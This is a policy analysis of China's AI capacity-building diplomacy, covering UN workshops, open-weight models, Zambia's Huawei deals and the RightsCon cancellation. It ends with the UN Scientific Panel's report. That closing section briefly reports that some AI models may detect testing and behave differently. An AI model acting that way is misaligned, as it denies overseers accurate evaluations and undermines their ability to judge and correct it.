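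On the day of the speech, several Chinese government departments also issued a plan for AI cooperation in eight areas. It calls for "more inclusive intelligent computing services", according to China's State Council (2026). If China provides it, cheap access to Chinese computing power would help poor countries more than more seminars would.

### What happens at a workshop

The Chinese government and the UN Secretariat held the first workshop in Shanghai in September 2024. Nearly 40 countries took part, according to Wang.

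The second workshop opened at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 12 May 2025, CGTN (2025) reported, and lasted six days. China Daily reported 37 representatives from 35 developing countries. Milambo spoke at the opening in person. Xue Lan, director of Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, gave the keynote lecture, according to Tsinghua University's *The Second Workshop on AI Capacity Building held*.

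The most detailed accounts are of the workshop that opened at East China Normal University in Shanghai on 20 October 2025 and also lasted six days. Yao et al. count 38 participants from 21 countries, while the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025) gives 20 countries. The subjects included ethics, global governance, and AI in industry and education. Participants also visited robotics centres, universities and medical institutions.

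On the Thursday they visited the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, where Chinese technology companies presented their "digital transformation solutions", according to *AI for all* (Bi, 2025). The institute's director, Song Haitao, who later spoke at the May 2026 meeting, invited them to take part in WAICO, an intergovernmental AI organisation that China was then planning. The week was partly a policy course and partly a showcase for Chinese companies and diplomacy.

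Seeing AI used in a hospital will still help an official who has to draft a national strategy or choose a supplier, though seeing only one country's suppliers is a poor basis for that choice. Six days of lectures and visits won't teach anyone to adapt or maintain a model. The UN divides AI skills into development, deployment and adoption, and the workshops prepare officials to make decisions about adoption.

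Two participants told the Shanghai government's press office what they had gained. Ahmed Saleh of Egypt's foreign ministry called three workshops in little over a year "remarkably fast", and said he had come to strengthen cooperation between Egypt and China. Dmitry Barovik, a mathematics professor from Belarus, was struck that every big Chinese company could build a large language model from scratch. Neither described anything he had learned to do, but they were speaking to their hosts in the middle of a course and may not have been asked about that.

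China's science ministry ran a longer course in Shanghai from 11 to 25 April 2026. It had 21 participants from 12 developing countries and 18 lecturers, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026). Lecture topics ranged from steelmaking and seismic exploration to the business of AI smartphones, and the associate dean of Fudan's School of Marxism spoke on AI and China's model of governance. The published programme lists lectures and visits but no practical session on running a model.

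An opinion article from the World Internet Conference (2026) mentions further courses in 2026 for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries, but it doesn't give their number or size.

### Why Fu's totals do not add up

On 6 May 2025 Fu said that China had held two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, with "over 180 participants from more than 40 countries". A year later Fu said that three workshops had drawn "nearly 200 representatives from member states". The additional workshop drew 38 people, although the difference between the two totals is less than 20.

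The attendance figures for individual workshops also conflict with Fu's earlier total. Beijing had 37 participants and Shanghai had 38 in October 2025, which leaves at most about 125 of the nearly 200 for the first Shanghai workshop. Fu's earlier total would then be right only if at least 55 people had attended the Beijing workshop, but 37 did, and it opened six days after Fu spoke.

The most likely explanation is that the two totals cover different people. "Participants" can include speakers, UN staff, Chinese officials and people from companies, while "representatives from member states" is narrower. Using the broader count for the early events and the narrower one for all three would explain the totals. It wouldn't explain how Fu could include a workshop that hadn't happened yet. He may have used the expected attendance for the following week, or he may have meant an earlier seminar in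 Beijing outside the numbered series. If there was such a seminar, China got a little closer to its ten than the numbering suggests.

The later total could also be lower if the organisers counted repeat visitors only once. Saleh had already been to China in May 2025, the month of the Beijing workshop. But repeat visits are unlikely to account for much of the gap, because each course had so few places.

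The later total, nearly 200, is safer to use because Fu specified whom it covered. It amounts to about one and a half people for each of the roughly 130 G77 countries. Some of these people will be the only ones in their ministries who work on AI, so the effect could be larger than you would expect from so few people, provided they stay in the job.

### From Zhejiang to Xi'an

The workshop that Fu announced in May 2026 took place, with the UN department DESA as co-host. DESA's head, Li Junhua, welcomed the participants in a video message dated 25 May and thanked the Chinese government, Zhejiang Province and Zhejiang University for their support.

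The United Nations message, *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*, describes several days of exchanges with people from government, universities, innovation hubs and companies. The stated aim was to connect the rules for AI with its practical use. Li Junhua concentrated on public administration and small businesses, and cited a 2024 UN survey which found that very few countries had rules for the ethical use of AI in government. This is DESA's field, and it is narrower and more practical than the subjects of the October workshop. An opening message can only set out what the organisers hoped for, and this one does not report who attended or what they learned.

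Two larger events followed that summer. Xi made his new promises in Shanghai in July, the day after China and 28 other countries signed the agreement founding WAICO. On 21 August the foreign ministry and Shaanxi Province hosted the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, in Xi'an at a "Convening on AI and Human Development", which was a conference rather than a course.

Sun Xiaobo of China's foreign ministry told the guests in Xi'an that China "always delivers on its promises". As evidence he listed the General Assembly resolution, the capacity-building plan, the AI+ initiative and WAICO. The plan and the initiative are themselves promises, the resolution encourages others to make promises, and WAICO is barely a month old. *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026) gives no figure for workshops held or people trained. Sun's most specific examples were of AI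 in Chinese museums and archaeology, including the restoration of the Terracotta Army. He also said that China helps other countries build models in their own languages, which is a better argument, but he didn't name any of these models.

### The vice-minister's three figures

At the May meeting, Chen Jiachang presented China as a supplier of AI. He said that China accounts for about 60 per cent of the world's AI patents and that its open-source communities have developed over 170,000 models and support over 20 million developers, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026).

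The newspaper gives no source for the patent share and does not specify whether Chen meant applications, many of which fail, or granted patents. Either way, a patent count measures legal claims to inventions, so a minor change to a camera counts as much as a new way of training models. The count also depends on which inventions the counter classes as AI, and it rises when governments reward companies and universities for filing, as Chinese local governments did for years.

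Patents are odd evidence of openness, because a patent publishes how an invention works but lets the owner stop others from using it, normally for twenty years, in the countries that granted it. An engineer in Lusaka can read a Chinese patent, and can use the method freely if the owner never sought protection in Zambia. That benefit is small, and a country's large share of patents is little evidence of how much anyone gains from it.

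The 170,000 models almost certainly come from ModelScope, a model-sharing website that Alibaba helped to found. It "hosts more than 170,000 open-source models" and serves over 25 million developers, according to Dou (2026). The site hosts models developed by others, including foreign companies such as France's Mistral, according to GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026).

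According to the same report, the collection grew from 70,000 to 170,000 models in nine months, or roughly 375 a day. The total counts uploads, most of which must be adapted, compressed or slightly altered copies of a much smaller number of originals, since nobody trains that many models from scratch. These copies can be valuable, because a version adapted to a local language is often just what a poor country needs.

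Chen's figure of 20 million developers is more conservative than Dou's 25 million. Yao et al. give over 20 million for the end of 2025 but call them registered users, which is probably the accurate term, since many people who open an account on such a site never build anything.

### Open-weight models

China's largest contribution so far is its open-weight models. Alibaba alone has released more than 460 in its Qwen family, and developers have built over 300,000 models from them, according to Fortune (2026). On Hugging Face, the American site where most developers get open models, Qwen models had about 2.05 billion downloads, including automated ones, in 2026 up to August. Google's models had 418 million and Meta's 227 million, according to CCPIT, China's trade promotion council.

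Alibaba itself counts more than 3 billion downloads across all sites. Fortune says all of these came in the past six months, whereas CCPIT calls the total cumulative. CCPIT is probably right, because Yao et al. put Qwen's Hugging Face downloads at just over one billion by February 2026, and adding the two billion from 2026 would give about three billion.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company's servers may download the same model each time they restart, which can add thousands of downloads without adding any users. A ministry may also download a model once and use it to serve a whole country. The totals are worldwide, so they don't show how much of the demand comes from developing countries.

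The best-known estimate for Africa comes from Microsoft's report on AI adoption in 2025, which put usage of DeepSeek at two to four times as high there as in other regions. DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model drew worldwide attention in January of that year. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has thin data on much of Africa, so the range is rough. Much of this use is probably of DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on the company's own machines. Its users gain a free service, but not the independence that comes from running the model locally.

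Models built on Chinese ones are firmer evidence. A team in Uganda used Qwen 3 to make Sunflower, which covers 31 Ugandan languages. Singapore's national AI programme switched from Meta's Llama to Qwen for a model of Southeast Asian languages, and Malaysian companies have built on models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to Yao et al. Laos develops its national model, LaoAI, through a joint centre with China.

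Uganda and Laos are the poorest countries on that list, and they got Chinese AI in different ways. The Lao and Chinese governments set up a centre and planned the work together, while a local team in Uganda adapted a free model, apparently without needing an agreement with anybody. Uganda's approach is much easier to copy. A Zambian university that wanted a good model of Bemba could start the same way if it had the recordings, the texts and a few people with the skills.

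The hardware needed depends on the model. Singapore's version is based on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and can run on consumer machines. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up some 335 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. It uses only a small share of its parameters for each word it writes, which saves computing time, but the whole model has to be held in memory, so it needs a server with several AI chips. Moonshot's Kimi models also need this kind of server. Most users in poor countries will use such models through a rented service or choose a smaller one.

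The Chinese government's share of the credit is debatable. Companies trained and published these models at their own expense and for their own commercial reasons. But the government has encouraged open release since at least 2023 and could have forbidden it.

Beijing might limit access to Chinese open models, according to media reports mentioned by Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the July conference. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China says companies might stop releasing open models because the largest ones cost so much that firms need to sell access to them, and because powerful open models are riskier to release. Schaefer took Xi's speech as a sign that China was not yet ready to give up on open source. If the releases did stop, countries would keep the models they already had, but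 these would slowly fall behind newer ones.

### Money, computing power and results

Chinese officials have published very little about what this work costs. Li Qiang said that the Global Development Initiative, China's general programme for developing countries, had mobilised more than $23 billion in four years. He gave no separate figure for AI, and "mobilised" can include loans and money from other funders.

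The largest claim about donated computing power comes from the World Internet Conference, which says the site ModelScope has given its users over 100 million hours of free time on AI chips. That averages about four hours for each of its 25 million users, which is enough to fine-tune a small model and so is useful to a student or a start-up. But many of the users are presumably in China, and the total doesn't show how many hours went to other developing countries.

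Almost all the evidence on results comes from the Chinese side. Lingua Sinica is independent of the Chinese government, but it logs events without following up on their effects. The Fudan review is the fullest survey, and its lead author, Yao Xu, also taught on the science ministry's course in April. The review uses the term "public goods" broadly, to include ordinary business such as driverless lorries at Felixstowe, a British port, and software that Alibaba supplies to a bank in the United Arab Emirates.

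They acknowledge that some projects have not yet been proven in continued operation. The few measured improvements they report come from companies. For example, a Chinese system for spotting ripe fruit raised yields on Malaysian palm plantations by more than 10 per cent, and an AstraZeneca tool built on Qwen made drug-safety reports more accurate. For the workshops, they give the number of participants, the subjects and the places visited. The first workshop ended more than two years ago, so China or the UN could now ask the officials who attended what they have used from it.

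## What does Zambia want from the partnership, and how freely does it act?

Zambia wants Chinese equipment, money and training, and wants Zambians to be able to run the resulting systems themselves. So far it has more agreements than working AI systems. It has cancelled, delayed and renegotiated Chinese digital projects when money was short or the terms were poor. But in April 2026 it stopped a large human-rights conference a week before it was due to open, probably at least partly because Chinese diplomats objected to guests from Taiwan.

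### What Zambian officials ask for

At the UN meeting, Milambo said capacity-building was "not a transfer" but a partnership. He wanted to avoid the familiar kind of transfer in which a foreign company installs a system, shows some staff how to use it and leaves, and the ministry then pays the company for every repair. The local engineers he asked for could do many of those repairs and tell the government whether a supplier's price was reasonable.

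Officials at home have been blunter. "Dependence on external technical expertise is a form of digital sovereignty risk," said Kasali Musenge, the government's chief technology officer, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov't* (2026). Digital sovereignty means a country's control over the data and systems it relies on. Musenge wanted every AI system in government to fit the national digital architecture, protect Zambia's control of its data and be secure by design. These requirements are sensible, but Zambia is short of people who can check whether a system meets them.

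Musenge was speaking at the congress where Zambia signed its memorandum with Huawei. Vice-President Mutale Nalumango called the memorandum "what meaningful international partnership looks like", Zambia Monitor reported. Her praise is compatible with Musenge's warning about dependence if Huawei's training produces people who can run the systems without Huawei. If it doesn't, the memorandum will increase that dependence.

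In August 2026 China and Zambia opened talks on AI infrastructure, skills and applications suited to local needs. Senior Zambian officials set conditions on sovereignty, according to *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China* (Whitehead, 2026). Musenge's requirements are a fair guide to what such conditions would involve. The Data Protection Act already gives Zambia a legal basis for some of them.

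At a seminar on AI cooperation that month, Chinese speakers proposed adapting AI to Zambian conditions and helping universities introduce AI courses, according to Zambia Monitor's *Techbytes*. Percy Chinyama, head of the Smart Zambia Institute, said the value of AI lay in "its power to build local capacity". China's ambassador, Han Jing, said China was ready to explore new projects in skills and infrastructure. By then the two sides were using much the same language, but they had not yet discussed prices, which could make agreement harder.

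Zambia also supports China's wider diplomacy on AI. Brilliant Habeenzu, the top civil servant in the technology ministry, said in November that Chinese-led cooperation gave countries an important opportunity to share in the technology, according to CRI Online's *中国倡议、多国参与！赞比亚科技部常务秘书谈AI全球共建共享* (2026). He noted that Zambia was a founding signatory of WAICO and warned that uneven development could widen the gap between countries. He was talking to a Chinese state broadcaster at a conference in China, so praise was to be expected, but his concern about the gap matches what Milambo said in New York.

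### What Zambia has so far

Most of the cooperation on AI is still a plan.

| Project | Date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei training for officials | Launch on 2 November 2026 | Under way |
| AI-focused Confucius Institute at Mulungushi University | Launch on 26 October 2026 | New, with no results yet |
| Training for 5,000 technology professionals | By 2028 | A promise in the Huawei memorandum |
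| AI services in all 25 ministries | No date | A promise in the Huawei memorandum |
| National AI data centre | No date | A feasibility study comes first |
| AI courses at universities | No date | A Chinese proposal |

The training for officials is the most immediately useful item. It included practical sessions as well as discussion, Xinhua reported, whereas the Chinese government's own workshops have consisted largely of lectures and visits. Chinyama told the officials that AI could help them rely less on paper and manage data better. An ordinary ministry could achieve these modest aims without an AI data centre.

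Confucius Institutes are Chinese-backed centres, usually at foreign universities, that mainly teach Chinese language and culture. The one at Mulungushi University is the first in Africa to focus on AI, according to Xinhua's *AI-focused Confucius Institute to advance Zambia-China cooperation* (2026). Kingsley Kalusha, who leads an association of Zambians who studied in China, expects it to build local capacity and help adapt AI to Zambia. A permanent centre could teach far more than a six-day workshop, provided its courses cover how to work with AI models as well as China's achievements in the field.

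Accounts of the data centre differ. Nalumango's office said that Huawei and Zambia would jointly invest in a centre to keep critical data in the country, according to Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership*. ITWeb Africa reported that Chinyama described a joint feasibility study. Such a study can show that a project isn't worth building, so it is too early to count the centre as a gain. Joint investment would also require Zambia to pay part of the cost.

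The memorandum is part of a wider programme with $100 million for 2,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, connections for 500 government institutions and four million digital identity documents by 2031. This basic work will probably matter to most Zambians sooner than the memorandum's AI provisions.

Zambia has bought some of this from Huawei before. In 2015 President Edgar Lungu's government borrowed from the Export-Import Bank of China for the Smart Zambia project, with Huawei as the main contractor. The first phase cost over $65 million and included a national data centre and a training centre for technology workers, according to Hangwei Li's *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* (2026). The second phase, worth $333.2 million, included another national data centre.

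AI needs different hardware from what Huawei installed a decade ago, so a new centre wouldn't simply duplicate the old one. But the old project shows what can go wrong. Finance ministry staff thought Huawei's prices were inflated. They told Li, for example, that an email system for 12,000 users cost nearly $2.5 million, or about $200 per user. One official believed that Zamtel, Zambia's own telecoms company, could have done the job for much less. The staff did not object formally, because the president wanted the project. The procurement authority approved the contract only after the government had signed it.

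### Copper, debt and other partners

Copper earns almost 80 per cent of Zambia's foreign exchange, and Chinese companies mine and buy it. Trade between the two countries reached $7.6 billion in 2025, including more than $5.6 billion of Zambian exports, according to Chinese government figures cited in Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia's Decision*. Zambia therefore sold China nearly three times as much as it bought. Other countries also want copper, so Zambia could probably replace a Chinese buyer more easily than a Chinese lender.

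Zambia owes $5.7 billion to China, its largest creditor among governments and their lending institutions. Chinese lenders made 82 recorded loan commitments to Zambia between 2000 and 2024, worth about $9.52 billion, according to a Boston University database that Li cites. Digital projects accounted for about a tenth of this. Zambia defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020 and then had to renegotiate with its creditors, including China.

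By late 2025 Zambia had restructured 94 per cent of its external debt, according to Youth Village Zambia's *Zambia Strengthens Economic Ties with China Through High-Level Post-Budget Dialogue*. When Premier Li Qiang visited in November 2025, he again promised China's support for resolving the debt, according to Efficacy News' *Zambia, China Strengthen Economic Ties After Premier Li's Visit*. China therefore probably had less power over Zambia as a creditor in 2026 than in the years after the default, when Zambia could not complete a restructuring without China. But Zambia still has to repay the remaining loans, and it may want new ones.

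China is becoming a more important investor in Zambia. It has put more than $2.3 billion into Zambian power stations and transmission lines. In April 2026 Zambia secured another $1.5 billion from a Chinese engineering company to add 900 megawatts of generating capacity, Just Security reports. Zambia needs this electricity for homes and mines, and would need it for any serious AI data centre. China has also become more important in health, where the United States used to be the main donor. China financed the expansion of a teaching hospital from 250 beds to 1,200.

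Western aid has become less dependable. The Trump administration made sudden cuts in 2025, so Zambia's government hopes to fill the gap with mining revenue, trade and investment, according to Megatrends Afrika, a German research project. Chinese companies have built much of the country's main digital infrastructure, but they aren't the only suppliers. Smart Zambia has backed a project by the South African mobile operator MTN, according to Developing Telecoms (2026).

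Li writes that some Zambians accuse President Hakainde Hichilema of being too close to the West and abandoning the country's long tradition of non-alignment. Cancelling a Chinese project can strengthen that accusation at home as well as annoy Beijing.

### How Zambia stopped RightsCon

RightsCon is a yearly conference on human rights and technology organised by Access Now, a digital-rights group. The 2026 conference was to open at the Mulungushi International Conference Centre in Lusaka on 5 May, the day of the UN meeting. More than 2,600 people planned to attend in person and 1,100 online, for a programme of over 500 sessions.

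The government had supported the conference. Access Now's staff first visited Zambia in 2024 and later signed a memorandum with the technology ministry. On 3 March 2026 the ministry welcomed the conference as consistent with the country's development plans, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The government issued another supportive press release on 26 April.

The next day the ministry telephoned Access Now to say that Chinese diplomats were putting pressure on the government because people from Taiwanese civil society planned to attend, according to Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026). China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island, as its territory and objects when other governments treat it as a separate country. Shortly afterwards, participants arriving in Zambia reported that immigration officers had told them the conference was off.

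On 28 April, a public holiday, a senior ministry official told Access Now informally that the government was going to cancel or postpone the event. He could not explain who had decided this or why, and he asked for the programme and the list of participants. State media announced a postponement at 9.33 that evening, when Access Now had still received no formal notice.

On 29 April Access Now's staff went to the ministry for a meeting that never took place, and left a letter asking for one. They received the ministry's first official letter later that day, over WhatsApp. Access Now then announced that RightsCon would not go ahead. The government never used the word "cancelled", but organisers cannot simply move a conference for thousands of people to another date with a week's notice.

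Several sources told Access Now that, in return for lifting the postponement, the government wanted the organisers to "moderate specific topics" and exclude at-risk groups, including the Taiwanese participants, even from online sessions. Access Now refused and published its account on 1 May.

Many small organisations lost money on flights and hotels. Semafor reported that UNESCO still held its World Press Freedom Day conference in Lusaka that week, but on a much smaller scale. Access Now later scheduled a 24-hour online summit for 22 September, according to RightsCon (2026).

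### The government's reasons

Zambia's ministers changed their explanation within a day. On 28 April the technology minister, Felix Mutati, said that some speakers and participants still needed administrative and security clearance, according to Daily Maverick (2026). He also cited "diplomatic protocols" and the need for a "consensus-driven platform", The Record reported. On 29 April the information ministry said it needed to know more about the topics to be discussed, to make sure they agreed with Zambia's "national values", according to Hendrix (2026), in *RightsCon Canceled After Zambia Requires 'Full Alignment' With 'National Values'*.

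Neither reason explains the timing. Access Now says it regularly briefed officials on the programme and the range of participants, and agreed a visa procedure, and that no one raised a concern about an applicant. If this is right, the government had months to ask for more information. Even a real problem with a few speakers would not normally require stopping more than 500 sessions.

At the end of May, the government acknowledged in written answers to a journalist that "diplomatic sensitivities that emerged shortly before the event" had played a part, alongside the reasons it had already given, Daily Maverick (2026) later reported. The quoted wording does not name a country. In October, Remy Ngoy Lumbu, a member of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, asked Zambia's delegation why the conference had been stopped, according to ISHR's *ACHPR89* (2026), but the report does not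 include an answer.

China's embassy in Lusaka did not immediately reply to Human Rights Watch, and its embassy in Washington did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to Satter (2026). The coverage includes no later Chinese reply. This silence is weak evidence, since Chinese embassies often ignore such questions.

### Did China cause it?

Documents and public statements show that the government endorsed the conference, reversed itself within two days and later conceded that its reversal had a diplomatic element. The claim that Chinese diplomats applied pressure is second-hand and comes mainly from Access Now's account of a call from an unnamed official. A Zambian activist on the local organising committee told Human Rights Watch that the Chinese government had complained to Zambian authorities about the invited Taiwanese participants. The activist may have learned of this from the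 same call, so the two accounts may not be independent. Human Rights Watch could not verify that China had played a role.

The claim that China's objection decided the matter is an inference, and the evidence isn't strong enough to state it as fact. The Strategist's *From protest to silence* (2026) does so, describing the conference centre as a hall that China helped to build and "later forced empty".

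Some of the circumstantial evidence is also weaker than it looks. China had announced a $14.6 million grant to Zambia three days before the postponement, and Taipei had hosted the previous RightsCon in 2025, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the RightsCon Cancellation Means for Digital Rights* (2026). But China regularly gives Zambia money, and this grant is tiny compared with the $5.7 billion debt. The choice of Taipei was public knowledge throughout the planning, so it can't explain a sudden change of mind.

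China also helped pay for the venue. Hendrix puts the Chinese donation at $30 million, while Human Rights Watch puts a Chinese-funded refurbishment at $60 million. The Zambian outlet News Diggers heard from "well-placed sources" that the government had stopped the conference because Taiwanese delegates might criticise China in a building that China had donated. This is a plausible reason for Zambian embarrassment, but it doesn't show that a Chinese diplomat asked for anything. Zambia signed the Huawei memorandum in the same building that May.

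The best circumstantial evidence comes from events in the region. China had just pressed three countries to refuse Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, use of their airspace, which blocked a visit to Eswatini planned for 21 April, according to Lingua Sinica's *China's Long Arm in Lusaka*. Eswatini is Taiwan's only diplomatic ally in Africa. Chinese diplomats in southern Africa were therefore paying close attention to Taiwan in the week that RightsCon ran into trouble. Amnesty International Taiwan and the Open Culture Foundation had arranged for Taiwanese representatives to attend, according to ANI.

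Some observers doubt that China was to blame. Eric Olander of the China Global South Project, which follows China's relations with developing countries, wrote that human-rights groups had blamed China without providing evidence. Sishuwa Sishuwa, a Zambian academic, argued that the story was too convenient because it let Hichilema's government hide its own motives. On that view, an official might have mentioned China only to deflect the organisers' anger.

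Those motives were real. Zambia was to hold a general election on 13 August, and the conference would have brought thousands of activists and journalists to the capital shortly before the official campaign began. They would probably have discussed the country's two cyber laws of 2025, which Human Rights Watch says the authorities have used to arrest political opponents. Daniel Sikazwe of the writers' organisation Zambian PEN had feared a cancellation for this reason, according to Index on Censorship's *The postponement of RightsCon* (2026).

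The conference could also have embarrassed both governments by drawing attention to a mining disaster. In February 2025 a dam holding mining waste at a Chinese state-owned company's site collapsed and released close to 50 million litres of toxic waste into the Kafue river system. Charles Mafa, an editor at an investigative journalism centre in Lusaka, told Index on Censorship that the disaster, and the government's obstruction of investigations into it, would have been a major topic at the conference.

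The domestic explanation does not easily explain the timing, however. Ministers had known about the election, the cyber laws and the dam for months, and they still endorsed the conference on 26 April. Something changed in the next two days, and Chinese pressure is the only specific reason anyone has reported. If Sishuwa is right that the government wanted to use China as an excuse, it is also hard to see why it spent a month giving the public other reasons. It may have expected Access Now to publish the accusation, but that would have been a roundabout way to find an excuse.

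Most likely, a Chinese objection started the reversal and domestic politics made it easy for Zambia to agree. A government confident about its human-rights record might have asked Access Now to find a compromise over the Taiwanese guests, but Zambia's government had its own reasons to prefer that RightsCon not take place. Hangwei Li (2026), in *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon*, also finds that Chinese pressure, domestic politics and shrinking freedom online together led to the cancellation. Just Security considers Chinese pressure the main catalyst and Zambia's democratic decline a meaningful additional cause.

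Access Now called the episode evidence of transnational repression, meaning a government's attempts to silence people beyond its borders. Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2026) instead calls it a dangerous form of foreign influence, because China did not threaten Chinese dissidents or members of its diaspora abroad. That description is more precise if the reports of Chinese pressure are correct.

No source so far links the cancellation to the UN meeting on the same day. The shared date looks like a coincidence, since the UN event was held during the week of a scheduled forum and Access Now had chosen Lusaka long before. There is also no sign that Milambo or his mission was involved in the decision. Still, when Milambo was telling governments to engage with AI on their own terms, his own government had just been accused of letting China influence who could discuss technology in Lusaka.

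### Where Zambia has refused or renegotiated

Zambian officials have more often resisted China over money. Hangwei Li reports that in 2022 Hichilema's government cancelled the part of Smart Zambia's second phase for which it had not yet drawn the loan. The government was willing to risk some ill feeling even though it still needed Chinese lenders to agree to restructure its debt. But the decision wasn't entirely free, because Zambia had defaulted and had to reduce new borrowing.

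Officials also slowed the surveillance part of Smart Zambia. It had stalled by 2019–2020 and never spread beyond limited trial areas. Later, under Hichilema, officials considered plans to expand it in Lusaka politically risky and financially questionable. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites an estimate that Zambia has spent more than $250 million on Chinese mass surveillance systems. Given Li's account, the amount spent doesn't show that such a system works or covers the country.

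The sharpest disputes were over a television project. Zambia borrowed $273 million from China to switch to digital broadcasting, and its state broadcaster set up a joint company called TopStar with the Chinese firm StarTimes. In 2019 the government deported TopStar's Chinese chief executive, officially for abusive language towards staff and officials. People at TopStar and the information ministry told Li that he was deported mainly because he had become too assertive in the partnership. Ten more Chinese employees lost their visas.

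In October 2023 Zambian officials travelled to Beijing to seek better terms for the unfinished parts of the television project. They asked for relief on about $13 million of debt. StarTimes agreed to consider this and promised to complete the remaining work within 13 months of a final agreement. This was real bargaining, though StarTimes did not commit to any debt relief.

The courts have sometimes resisted too, though slowly. In May 2025, after the Chinese Chamber of Commerce complained of defamation, the Lusaka High Court blocked a News Diggers documentary about Chinese businesses in Zambia. It issued the order the day before the film's release, without notifying the outlet. The court lifted the order two months later, after hearing the journalists, and found that the alleged defamation had not directly targeted the chamber, Lingua Sinica reports.

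These cases differ from RightsCon in what China stood to lose. A Chinese bank or company can accept a smaller contract, replace a manager or wait longer for its money. But the Chinese government treats Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty and leaves other governments much less room to compromise. Zambia could probably reject an overpriced data centre, but it would struggle to host Taiwanese speakers at an AI conference in Lusaka if China objected. Zambia also had little to gain from defending RightsCon, whereas cancelling part of a loan saved it money.

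Zambia's ability to bargain, even over money, depends on people who know the earlier deals. Li cites estimates that Hichilema's government had removed over 300 civil servants, including 76 directors, by 2024. Many of the officials who took over digital projects told Li they knew little about Smart Zambia or the television scheme and complained of missing documents. The staff who assess Huawei's next data centre may therefore not know what went wrong with the last one.

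Hichilema won a second term in August 2026 with over 2.9 million votes, more than half the total, according to Xinhua's *China congratulates Zambian President Hakainde Hichilema on re-election* (2026). His government, which cancelled part of Smart Zambia and stopped RightsCon, will therefore also negotiate the Huawei data centre. It can ask for a published price, a delivery schedule, and the access and training Zambian engineers need to maintain the system themselves, none of which Lungu's government got in 2015.

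## What is the UN itself doing, and who would pay?

The UN now has a yearly forum on AI governance, a panel of scientists and a network of training centres. Guterres also wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for basic AI capacity in the poorest countries. By early December 2026 the General Assembly had not created the fund, and no government, including China's, appeared to have pledged money to it.

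The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel cover the policy and science that Gill called for in May. The General Assembly set up both in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Gill also asked for capacity-building, which the network of centres is meant to provide. The fund would serve the same purpose, but it does not exist.

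### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 1,000 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. UNCTAD's earlier count implied that only about 75 UN members took part in the major discussions on governing AI. Many more countries came to Geneva, although a government commits to less by attending a two-day meeting than by joining a standing initiative.

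One group of sessions was about AI divides. According to the United Nations, its mandate covered access to AI applications, high-performance computing, the skills to use it, and open-source software, data and models. This list closely resembles the one Fu gave in May.

Several organisations wanted the Dialogue to address funding as well. In a joint submission that May, CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an international coalition on online rights, asked it to advance the Global Fund (CCG and GNI, 2026). The South Centre said in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) that commitments need to be "backed by financing". Civil society groups also wanted governments to build institutional and human-rights capacity alongside technical skills, according to GNI's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. A country would then learn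 to challenge an AI system's decisions as well as to run one.

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the Dialogue, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They saw four areas of "emerging convergence". One is human rights, especially the protection of children, and another is international cooperation. The other two are that countries need capacity as well as access, and that closing the divides in computing power, data and skills takes "sustained investment", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. ODET is the UN office for digital technology, which Gill heads. None of the four includes a fund, an amount or a payer.

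The summary gives the chairs' view of what they heard, so it doesn't bind the governments that attended. According to IT-Online (2026), Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, had hoped the Dialogue would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", an allusion to the 1945 conference where governments signed the UN Charter.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back to back with the next STI Forum. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it, and the Center on International Cooperation expects them to work towards common understandings on a few priorities. Reaching these will be harder than writing a summary, because every government will have to accept the wording.

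AI already gets plenty of attention at the UN, but mentioning it in a speech doesn't commit a government to funding anything. At the General Assembly's gathering of leaders in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### What the Scientific Panel concluded

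The panel assesses research by others, much as the UN's climate panel does, and does not prescribe policy. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and will publish a full one in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The main conclusion is that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. On one test of doctoral-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent. Once several models score that high, the test can no longer show which is best. Some models may also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

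The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the result as an evidence dilemma. Governments want evidence before they make rules, but those that wait for firm proof of a harm may miss the chance to prevent it. Governments that act early can also make the wrong rules, so the dilemma doesn't settle what they should do. But it is a good reason to pay people to test AI systems now.

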